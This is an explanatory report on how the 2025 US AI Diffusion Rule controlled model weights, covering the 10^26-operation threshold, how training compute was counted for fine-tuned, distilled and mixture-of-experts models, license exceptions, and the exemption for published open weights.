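# How the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule Treated Model Weights Derived from Other Models

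## What was the AI diffusion rule, and what did it control?

The AI diffusion rule was a US export regulation issued in January 2025 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules on exporting items with both civil and military uses. The rule, published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was the first such regulation to control the weights of AI models, which are the numerical values a model learns in training. It also put a worldwide license requirement on advanced AI chips.

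The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. It took effect on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, two days later. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply, though some security conditions for data centers were not due until January 15, 2026. Companies could use the new license exceptions immediately, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Two days before the May deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter article (Gayed, 2026), reported the formal repeal.

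A Federal Register rule has a preamble, which explains the agency's reasons, and regulatory text, which amends the Code of Federal Regulations. Only the regulatory text is law. In this rule the two sometimes conflict, occasionally on who would get a license.

### Why BIS wanted to control weights

To make an AI model, a developer first designs an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and writes it in code. Training then feeds the model large quantities of data and gradually adjusts the numbers that determine how heavily each operation counts. Those numbers are the weights, which the rule also calls parameters. Without trained weights, the architecture and code produce only meaningless output. Someone who has all three can run the model on their own machines.

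BIS gave several reasons for singling out model weights. Producing them for an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more, whereas architectures and code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer. Yet a thief can copy the finished file with basic equipment and send it anywhere instantly. BIS argued that a terrorist group that obtained the file might keep the model's full range of abilities permanently, and that even one leak would make further copying hard to stop.

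The other worry was that someone who holds a model's weights can more easily remove its safeguards. Developers usually build these in to stop a chatbot from helping with nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapons.

### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under *Part 734*, which defines their scope, the regulations cover nearly everything inside the United States, US-origin items wherever they are, and certain foreign-made items with a US connection. Not every item they cover needs an export license. To determine whether one is needed, an exporter checks, among other things, the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a reason for control and the destinations to which the control applies.

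A license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a transaction. BIS often reviews applications under a presumption of approval, which means the applicant can expect to get the license, or a presumption of denial, which means the applicant can expect a refusal unless they overcome the presumption. A License Exception removes the need to apply. BIS's *License Exceptions* (2023), part 740 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), defines it as an authorization to export or reexport, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a license.

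The EAR distinguish three kinds of movement, which are easy to picture with a file of weights:

- Copying the file from a server in Virginia to one in Ireland is an export.
- Copying it onward from Ireland to Brazil is a reexport.
- If the company in Brazil hands the file to another company in Brazil, that is an in-country transfer, meaning a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

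Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". This matters to AI companies with foreign staff. The diffusion rule waived the license requirement for deemed exports of model weights to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other favored places. The preamble's looser phrase, "persons employed", could include temporary staff, but the legal text does not cover them.

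Sending or storing technology under end-to-end encryption that meets federal standards does not count as an export, even if the files cross a border, provided that nobody else receives the means to decrypt them and nobody deliberately stores them in an arms-embargoed country. A server ordinarily has to decrypt weights to run them, so this helps more with backup copies than with models in use.

### The larger part of the rule: chips

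Most of the rule concerned chips. A country can get a frontier model by training one, which takes a large cluster of advanced chips, or by obtaining the weights of a finished one, and BIS set out to control both routes. Exporters already needed licenses to send advanced chips to some groups of countries. The rule extended that requirement worldwide, then relaxed it for some destinations. Companies based in the favored countries could generally keep buying chips there without a license. Nothing changed for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries that the EAR call Country Group D:5, including China. Each country in between got an allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capability, for 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval until a country had used up its allocation and deny applications after that, with separate routes for small orders and for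 data-center operators that passed a security review. Akin Gump's law firm summary, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), describes the design common to chips and weights as a global license requirement, with exceptions where the risk is low and security conditions where it is higher.

### ECCN 4E091 and the 10^26 line

The rule controlled model weights through one new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091. The entry covered the parameters of any model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'", meaning the mathematical operations of pre-training and all later training. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models that took less training than would be needed to match the best published model.

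A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days, which fits BIS's description of thousands of chips working for months.

BIS was concerned about what a model can do, and it used the amount of computing as "a reasonable proxy" for performance. Research had shown that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset and the amount of computing. Experts disagreed about which of the first two matters more, but they generally agreed that, for a fixed architecture, more computing goes with better performance. The measure is also convenient because developers of advanced models set a computing budget before they begin. BIS added that it would consider better measures as they appeared.

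BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26. It argued that controlling models below that level would be ineffective, because their weights were already on servers across the globe and foreign developers offered models of that class too. Government experts also believed that the next generation of models, at 10^26, would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. BIS wrote that the smaller models had "shown concerning capabilities" as well, so the threshold reflected where it thought a control could still work, not where it thought the risk began.

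Training compute is weakest as a proxy for capability with the models this report covers, those derived from other models. The proxy applies "for a fixed architecture" and does not account for differences in method. A developer who starts from an existing model can get much of its ability with a small fraction of the computing used to train the original. A threshold measured in operations therefore makes sense for derived models only if it also counts the original's training, and whether it did depended on the rule's detailed wording.

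### Who needed a license, and who could expect one

Under section 742.6(a)(13), exporters needed a license to send 4E091 weights to any destination, including Canada and Britain. The official reason for control was regional stability. A separate anti-terrorism control applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025).

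An application's prospects depended on a list of 19 places in paragraph (a) of Supplement No. 5 to part 740, here called the listed countries. They are the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. BIS chose them because their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and because it expected their firms to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests or brought economic benefits. The list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland and Austria.

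The rule contains three different accounts of how BIS would have reviewed license applications for model weights. On page 4554 of the preamble, BIS wrote that it would apply a presumption of denial to "every license application", because a single diversion could do extreme harm. On the next page, the presumption is denial for destinations outside the listed countries and approval for destinations inside them. Section 742.6(b)(14), which is the law, sets a presumption of denial if the end user or its ultimate parent is headquartered outside the listed countries, and no presumption otherwise.

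| End user and location of the weights | Preamble, p. 4554 | Preamble, p. 4555 | Section 742.6(b)(14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German company, its data center in Germany | Denial | Approval | No presumption |
| German company, its data center in Brazil | Denial | Denial | No presumption |
| German company, its data center in China | Denial | Denial | No presumption |
| Brazilian company, its data center in Germany | Denial | Approval | Denial |
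| Brazilian company, its data center in Brazil | Denial | Denial | Denial |

The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the policy as the regulatory text does, as depending on where a company is headquartered. The preamble's broadest version looks like loose drafting, since it cites section 742.6(a)(12) as the location of the policy, while the paragraphs BIS added for weights are (a)(13) and (b)(14). The conflict also matters less than the table suggests, because a License Exception was available for a German company's sites in Germany and Brazil, so the company would seldom have needed to apply for them. The Chinese site is unusual because the exception did not cover it, yet the text set no presumption against the application.

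For companies based elsewhere, the terms for weights were much stricter than those for chips. A Brazilian buyer could expect approval for chips until Brazil had used up its allocation, but for weights it faced a presumption of denial from the start. The difference follows from BIS's view that diverted weights, unlike a diverted shipment of chips, can be copied without limit.

### License Exception AIA

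The only License Exception available for 4E091 weights was the new Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), in section 740.27. It let an exporter send weights without a license to a company if the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a listed country. The company also had to be located outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and the weights had to go into a facility that met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of BIS's data-center guidelines (Supplement No. 10 to part 748). An American developer could therefore use the exception to run its model from its own servers in India, but not to give the weights to an Indian company.

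These were the conditions with the January 2026 deadline, and they were demanding:

- Paragraph 14 deals with the site. The data center had to meet security controls at the level of FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's baselines for cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The core server areas could have no windows. The operator needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time.
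- Paragraph 15 deals with the weights. They had to sit on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data, and the operator had to limit how fast information could leave through every interface that gave access to them. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow and thoroughly reviewed interface. For weights that fill one terabyte, that six-month mark works out at about 63 kilobytes a second.
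- Paragraph 18 deals with staff. The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access, turn away people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, and run a program against insider threats.

The preamble is inconsistent about whether a company inside a listed country also had to meet these conditions. In one passage BIS described them as protection for places with a heightened risk of diversion, and in another it made the whole exception depend on them. The regulatory text suggests that such a company did have to meet them. The basic authorization in Section 740.27(a), for companies located in listed countries, covers only chips and related software and technology, while weights are covered in the paragraph that contains the storage conditions. On that reading, a British company storing weights in London also needed the guards and the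 annual audit.

### Access without the weights

Most people who use a closed model never hold its weights. They use a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers while the weights stay on those servers. BIS wrote that the rule imposed no new restrictions on this kind of access. It considered this an advantage of controlling where weights and chips are physically located, because the rest of the world could keep using even the most advanced models. The rule therefore didn't limit how much API access a company in Brazil could buy, even if the company had almost no chance of getting a license for the model's weights.

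### Four kinds of derived model

With a model that one developer trains from scratch and keeps closed, the 10^26 line is simple enough to apply. Many models start from other models, however, and the rule had to sort four kinds of these:

- Models built on published weights. A company downloads an open-weight model and trains it further for its own purposes. BIS wanted to leave ordinary fine-tuning of this sort alone, so it had to decide how much additional training was too much.
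- Models modified from closed weights. A developer fine-tunes its controlled model, or compresses it by storing each weight less precisely (quantization). The new file differs from the old one and may be much smaller, but it holds much of what the original training produced.
- Models trained on another model's outputs. Here nobody needs to touch the original weights. A developer collects a large number of answers, perhaps through an API, and trains a new model on them.
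- Models made abroad. BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule for these, section 734.9(l), which extended US law to 4E091 weights produced outside the United States on chips or servers that were themselves under the EAR and in certain control-list entries. A note to that section keeps such weights within its reach after fine-tuning or quantization.

A model can belong to several of these groups. For example, if a laboratory in Paris fine-tunes the closed weights of an American model on answers from a third company's model, the result belongs to every group except the first.

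## How was the computing used to train a model counted?

Whether these models' weights needed a license depended first on how many operations were used to train them. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained how to count the operations in Technical Note 2 to ECCN 4E091. The count includes pre-training (the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text) and "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning". It excludes collecting and curating the training data.

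Curation often involves running AI models too. For Llama 3, a family of open-weight models, Meta used small classifier models to score web pages for quality and pick out those with code and mathematics, according to its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). On a plain reading of the note, the operations those classifiers performed don't count.

BIS did not mention experiments or abandoned runs. They probably don't count either, because an abandoned run contributes nothing to the finished weights. Excluding them would leave out a lot of computing. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI training, put OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on research computing at about $9 billion. It put the cost of training Grok 4, a very large xAI model, at around $500 million.

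### The rule's formula

BIS illustrated the count with about the simplest network possible: one layer with I inputs and O outputs, in which a single weight connects each input to each output. The number of weights, N, is therefore I × O. The calculation goes like this:

1. In the forward pass, the model turns an input into an output. Each weight multiplies one input and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per weight, or 2N.
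2. In the backward pass, training works back from the error in the output to find out how to adjust each weight. This takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how much each weight contributed to the error, and the other finds how much each input did, which the layer before needs for its own adjustments. Together they take 4N.
3. Each data point therefore takes 6N operations, and a dataset of D points takes 6ND.

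A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, so it needs 12 operations forward and 24 backward for each data point. (A model with only one layer has no earlier layer to inform, so it could skip half of the backward pass. BIS's figure really describes a layer inside a deeper network.)

A language model's data points are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The formula 6ND slightly undercounts the operations in training these models, because it leaves out operations that compare tokens with one another and involve no weights. BIS asked for the operations in "all steps" of training, so a developer close to the threshold would have needed a fuller count. BIS also wanted the count made "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations", which seems to mean that a developer could not lower its total by, for example, using less precise arithmetic.

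For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the rule's threshold of 10^26.

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in that family, was well under the threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.79 × 10^25 operations, close to Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25. Reaching 10^26 would have required training the same model on about 41 trillion tokens. Meta's figure covers only pre-training. The rule would also have counted later training, but this was usually small at the time. Epoch AI estimated that until recently most language models used about 100 times as much computing in pre-training as in everything afterwards.

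BIS described the threshold as "more than" 10^26 in several places in the preamble, but the entry itself covers "10^26 or more", so it would include a model at exactly 10^26.

### Later training adds to the total

Further training adds to a model's existing count of operations. Suppose a developer has a closed model with a trillion parameters, trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^26. If the developer trains it with another 10^25 operations, or about 1.7 trillion tokens, the total becomes 1.05 × 10^26 and the new weights fall under 4E091. They cross the threshold about halfway through the extra training. The old version stays outside 4E091 because its training never reached the threshold.

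Technical Note 2 applies the same way no matter who does the later training, or when. A customer that fine-tunes its own copy of the closed model would also start its count at 9.5 × 10^25, so it would need to know that figure, which may be hard to get. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, and that the most capable systems are the least transparent.

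BIS calculated training compute as a running sum of operations, with two adjustments. It made an allowance for additional training on published weights, and in some cases it added operations from a "teacher" model whose outputs had served as training data.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

The example in Technical Note 2 is a "densely connected" layer, which uses every weight for every input. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the network's many sub-networks, called experts. BIS did not say whether N should be all the parameters of such a model or only the active ones.

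The choice makes a large difference. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that its open-weight model of that name had a trillion parameters, used 32 billion of them for each token, and was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token, which it sends to 16 of 896 experts, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The table assumes, purely for comparison, that K3 was trained on as many tokens as K2.

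| Model | Parameters counted | 6ND with 15.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion (active) | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (all) | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion (active) | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (all) | 2.6 × 10^26 |

The better reading is to count only the active parameters, because BIS defined the total by the operations that training requires, and an expert performs none for a token it does not process. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, also uses active parameters when it applies 6ND to mixture-of-experts models. Still, a cautious exporter with a closed model like K3 would have wanted BIS to confirm this reading in writing.

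### Reinforcement learning

The other gap concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model thus produces much of its own training material. Generating each token takes a forward pass, or about 2N operations, before any learning happens.

The case for counting the operations that generate the attempts looks stronger than the case against. Those operations are arguably among "all steps" of the training process, and the attempts are part of the training loop, which can't run without them. A developer could argue that the attempts are training data and that generating them is a form of collection, which BIS excluded. Technical Note 3 does count some operations spent on generating data, but BIS seems to have written it mainly for data generated by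 a separate model.

Whether a model needs a license could depend on whether the computing used to generate its training data counts. Suppose a closed model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, has used 9 × 10^25 operations in training so far. In reinforcement learning, it generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best quarter. That training adds 6 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.6 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold. If generating the attempts counts as well, it adds another 8 × 10^24, and the total is 1.04 × 10^26.

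This mattered less when training after pre-training was only about 1 percent of the total. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase this later training tenfold every four months. At that pace it would match pre-training in eight months, though Epoch did not expect such growth to last much beyond a year. One example of the scale is Moonshot AI's K3, for which the company created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated computing environments in which the model could act) for training and evaluation, according to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

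### How well does computing track capability?

Counting training compute is useful only if the total is related to what a model can do, and there is decent evidence that it is, within limits. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the training compute of language models from their benchmark scores alone, and checked the method on models whose true figures it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 operations, against a true figure of 3.8 × 10^25. It did much worse on DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, for which it gave 4.6 times as much computing as the developer had used.

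An error of that size is tolerable for telling one generation of models from the next, but large for a legal threshold. Two equally capable models could easily have been trained with 7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and only the second model's developer would need a license. Epoch also got this accuracy after restricting its comparison to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. The relationship between computing and capability is looser across models made by different methods.

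Developers' training methods have changed considerably since January 2025. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI attributed this to the techniques behind "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. It estimated that these techniques let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance, but warned that the figure was rough and varied by benchmark.

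More computing did not reliably produce a better model, either. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Grok 4 scored 147.4 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. The margin of error on Grok 4's score nearly reaches GPT-5's score, so the two may be about equal, but Grok 4 took more computing to train. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported a suspicion that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

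The gains continued in 2026. Moonshot AI reported that K3's design and training were about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If that ratio held at larger scales, a result that took 10^26 operations with the old methods would take 4 × 10^25 with the new ones. A developer could then match the capability of a model BIS had meant to control while staying well below the threshold.

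Another problem is that Technical Note 2 covers only training, not the computing a model uses to answer questions. A reasoning model can often do better on a hard question if its user lets it work for longer, and this adds nothing to the count. Epoch AI did not try to infer training compute from benchmark scores for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their heavy use of computing at answer time may change the relationship between the two. Anyone who obtained such a model's weights could also let it work for longer on their own chips to get better answers.

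BIS acknowledged part of this in the preamble, where it wrote that proprietary algorithmic advances had let developers of closed models get more capability from the same computing. Benchmarks were an obvious candidate for the better measure that BIS had said it would consider, and BIS already relied on them in the entry to identify the most advanced published model. But a developer can't run benchmarks until it has a model to test, whereas it can plan its computing in advance. Counting operations was a reasonable first filter in January 2025 for models built by similar methods at about the same time, but 10^26 operations was much harder to defend as a fixed threshold meant to last for years.

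### How many models are above 10^26?

The public figures are sparse. By about mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10^25 operations, and its estimates put only two of them above 10^26:

- xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the institute gives a margin of a factor of three for its most confident records. Even if the estimate is too high by that much, Grok-3 is over the line.
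- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labeled this estimate speculative and thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side.

Epoch AI has since estimated Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 and called it the largest known training run. That makes three models with published estimates above the 10^26 threshold, and their developers released all three with closed weights. GPT-4.5 might be a fourth. Epoch listed it at 6.4 × 10^25, but a few months later expected its training cost to be only slightly below Grok 4's, which would suggest a total above 10^26.

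Three is almost certainly too low for late 2026, because Epoch had no figure for several of the models on its list and found that the computing used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one, and more than 200 by 2030.

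These projections also leave out most derived models. For example, Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. Under the rule, each fine-tuned version of a closed model above the compute threshold would have been a separate set of weights to classify.

In Epoch's mid-2025 list, no open-weight model had an estimate above 10^26 operations, and Llama 3.1 405B had the highest. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is probably also below 10^26. Counting only active parameters, it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach that number. *UberWeb* lists 36 trillion for the open-weight Qwen3 models. If Kimi K3 was pre-trained on a similar amount, reinforcement learning would have had to account for most of the computing needed to reach 10^26.

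Epoch AI concluded that regulators who use a compute threshold will have to either handle a rapidly growing number of models or keep raising the threshold. BIS did not include scheduled increases in 4E091, but the exemption tied to the best published model meant the threshold could in practice rise as open models improved.

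## Why were published weights exempt, and what counted as published?

The rule did not cover a model's weights once its developer had published them. Note 1 to ECCN 4E091 set no upper limit on the number of training operations, so a developer could have trained an open-weight model with 10^27 operations and sent it anywhere in the world without a license. What counted as published also mattered for derived models, because their terms often depended on the status of the model they came from.

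Note 1 uses the definition of "published" in section 734.7(a) of the EAR. BIS adopted the basic definition in 2016 and has amended the section since. Its 2016 guidance deals with theses, journal articles and scientific conferences. The version of the section in force in August 2026 still doesn't mention AI models, so applying it to weights takes some interpretation.

### The definition

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, from the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, unclassified technology or software is published when it is "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section gives five examples:

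- subscriptions that anyone can buy
- libraries that are open to the public
- unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show that the interested public can generally attend
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a publicly available website
- manuscripts, datasets, algorithms and similar material sent to editors, conference organizers or certain researchers, with the intention of making it public if it is accepted for publication or presentation

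BIS put model weights in a technology entry (the "E" in 4E091), so they count as technology for this purpose. Published technology is outside the entire EAR, not just 4E091.

Two exceptions keep some published material under the EAR, and neither covers model weights. One covers some encryption software, unless it meets further conditions. The other covers files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. BIS could have amended the section to add a third exception for the most powerful AI models, so the exemption for open weights was a choice.

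### Which releases counted

A free download from a public website is the clearest case of publication, since the section lists internet posting as an example. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) states that copyright protections are not among the relevant restrictions, so keeping the copyright makes no difference. One commenter had called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the definition set no minimum time for the file to stay up, but BIS confirmed that technology published this way is not subject to the EAR.

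According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's frequently asked questions (2016) on the same revisions, the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question", so a scientist can send a paper to a foreign publisher without a license. The same reasoning would cover a developer that uploads weights to a foreign site for immediate release. It is less clear that this reasoning would cover copying the weights to a foreign data center months before release.

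**Downloads with a license or a form.** Many open-weight models come with conditions. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who passes on the model to include an attribution notice, and requires users to follow trade laws and Meta's acceptable use policy. According to *Open weights, open questions*, an article in the legal technology trade publication ComplexDiscovery, Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K3 requires attribution in large consumer products and requires high-revenue companies that resell the model as a service to make a separate agreement.

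Lawyers and commentators have read the definition differently. The law firm WilmerHale, in its summary *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), expected many open-weight models to be exempt "depending on the terms of their license". *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats every open-weight model as published automatically and gives Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen as examples.

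WilmerHale's reading is closer to the text, but a model released under a license like Meta's or Moonshot's would probably still have been exempt. The definition covers restrictions on dissemination, and most of the terms in these licenses restrict use. Someone who is barred from using a model for a certain purpose, or who must include a notice, can still give others a copy. A journal article also counts as published even though the copyright owner can stop others from reprinting it. To disqualify a model, a restriction must presumably go further than copyright, as a confidentiality agreement does.

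The preamble supports this reading too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined a closed-weight model as one "with weights that are not published", which leaves no category for an open-weight model whose license keeps it from counting as published. Llama 3.1 405B, the most heavily trained open model on Epoch AI's list, came with a Meta license. It would be odd for BIS to exempt open models but exclude the most prominent one.

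An analogous older EAR provision on encryption, as reproduced by CaseMine, kept publicly available source code eligible for a License Exception even if users had agreed to pay royalties on products they developed with it. This suggests that BIS can regard code as public despite commercial terms, but BIS wrote that allowance into the encryption provision and not into section 734.7. Weights would have been much harder to treat as published if their license prohibited users from passing them on at all, or from passing them on to people in certain countries.

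Requiring a form before download raises a similar problem. If everyone who enters a name and an email address gets the file, the form resembles a subscription that is open to anyone. The BIS questions and answers also treat a library as open to the public even if it controls entry for security reasons. But if the developer reads the forms and rejects some people, the weights are not clearly available to the public, and the section doesn't define how many refusals would be too many.

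**Release to selected researchers.** Weights that go only to vetted researchers, who agree not to share them, are not published. There are two possible exceptions:

- The section covers material sent to "researchers conducting fundamental research" with the intention of making it public if it is accepted for publication or presentation. BIS defines fundamental research as work whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The list of eligible material is broad enough to include weights, but the condition about acceptance makes sense for a paper and not for a model file.
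- BIS advised that a company can share proprietary information with a university without a license if their agreement lets the university publish it freely. A developer could use this only by giving the researchers the right to release its model.

Neither exception helps much in the ordinary case, where a developer sends a model to outside testers before it has decided whether to publish.

The text does not settle what happens if someone leaks a closed model online, or steals one and posts it. A commenter raised the general problem before the 2016 revision, pointing out that the definition did not seem to cover information "posted by someone other than the rightful owner". The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed and left such cases to other laws.

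On a literal reading, stolen weights posted online would count as published, because anyone could download them without agreeing to keep them secret. The control would then end for everyone, including the company they were stolen from. However, BIS said only that copyright and property rights in the physical medium don't count as restrictions, so the owner's trade-secret rights might still count as one. The literal reading seems better, if only because a license requirement does little good once a file is freely available. The exemption would not cover weights that a thief sold privately to one government, since they would never have reached the public.

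The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never had to decide any of these cases under 4E091. When it formally rescinded the diffusion rule in its regulation *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS stated that the rule had never been enforced.

### Why BIS exempted open weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the exemption on page 4554 of the preamble. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so in January 2025 the exemption released no model that the rule would otherwise have controlled. BIS and other agencies also judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because open-model developers had used less computing power and partly because closed-model developers had better methods that they kept secret.

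BIS also argued that open weights benefit more groups than closed weights do. It observed that only three groups can make full use of a closed model's weights: its developer, companies that negotiate with the developer or a deployer, and criminals who steal them. Open weights are available to small research groups working on safety or on defenses against cyberattacks, and to governments that want to assess the risks for themselves. They also help small companies that have expertise the large AI developers lack. BIS gave the example of translation, where small companies had used open-weight models to build many of the leading applications.

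BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks, but that qualification appears only in the preamble. Note 1 had no expiry date. It would have continued to apply until BIS issued another rule, even if an open model had passed 10^26 operations or overtaken every closed one.

For its plans beyond January 2025, BIS relied on *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the report, and NTIA received 332 public comments. NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against set benchmarks, and act if the risks grew, possibly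 by restricting access to models.

NTIA looked at marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models and other technology. This comparison is sensible, but its result depends on what models can do at the time. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and BIS went somewhat further when it "determined" that the benefits were greater than the risks.

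Following NTIA's recommendation, BIS promised that the government would "continue to actively monitor" the risks. The main problem with this approach, which NTIA had already identified, is that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. BIS could then have controlled later models, but it could not have recalled those already released. A website can delete a set of weights, but people who have downloaded them can keep sharing them. The French company Mistral AI even released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed to prevent any one party from controlling distribution. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that developers lose control at publication and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

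### A developer could end the control on its own model

BIS also protected publication in its security guidelines for data centers, Supplement No. 10 to part 748. Under the final clause, nothing in the guidelines applies to or prevents "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". Without this clause, a developer that stored its model under License Exception AIA and then published it might have broken the limits on how quickly information could leave the data center.

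The word "intentional" matters because section 734.7(a) has no equivalent. If an operator's poor security let a thief post a model online, the weights might count as published from then on, but the operator could not use this clause to excuse the breach.

Together, the clause and Note 1 let a developer lawfully end the control on its own model by publishing the weights. Suppose an American company had a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It would have needed a license to give a copy to a company in Brazil, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. If it had instead posted the weights on a public website, anyone in Brazil or China could have downloaded them without a license.

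The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knowingly let companies remove their technology from the EAR by publishing it. When a commenter observed in 2016 that the definition of "published" seemed to allow this, BIS confirmed that it did.

Outside scrutiny and use by small companies largely depend on wide release, which can justify treating it more leniently than private sharing, but much of the danger depends on it too. BIS had justified the control by warning that a terrorist group might permanently acquire an advanced model's full abilities, and publication would give the group those abilities. In practice, the rule relied on developers' reluctance to give away models that had been very expensive to develop. That was a reasonable assumption about a company that sold access to its best model, but a weaker one if the company made its money elsewhere or saw publication as a way round the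 rule.

### Are weights protected speech?

BIS's reasons on page 4554 concern costs and benefits, but the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, was also a reason to be careful about restricting publication. In the 1990s, the US government used export controls to stop people from publishing encryption software, and some of them sued on First Amendment grounds.

The best-known case began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share its source code, the form of a program that people write and read, or a paper describing the method. A district court ruled that both were speech and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning one imposed before the speech takes place. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled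 for Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's case summary, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999).

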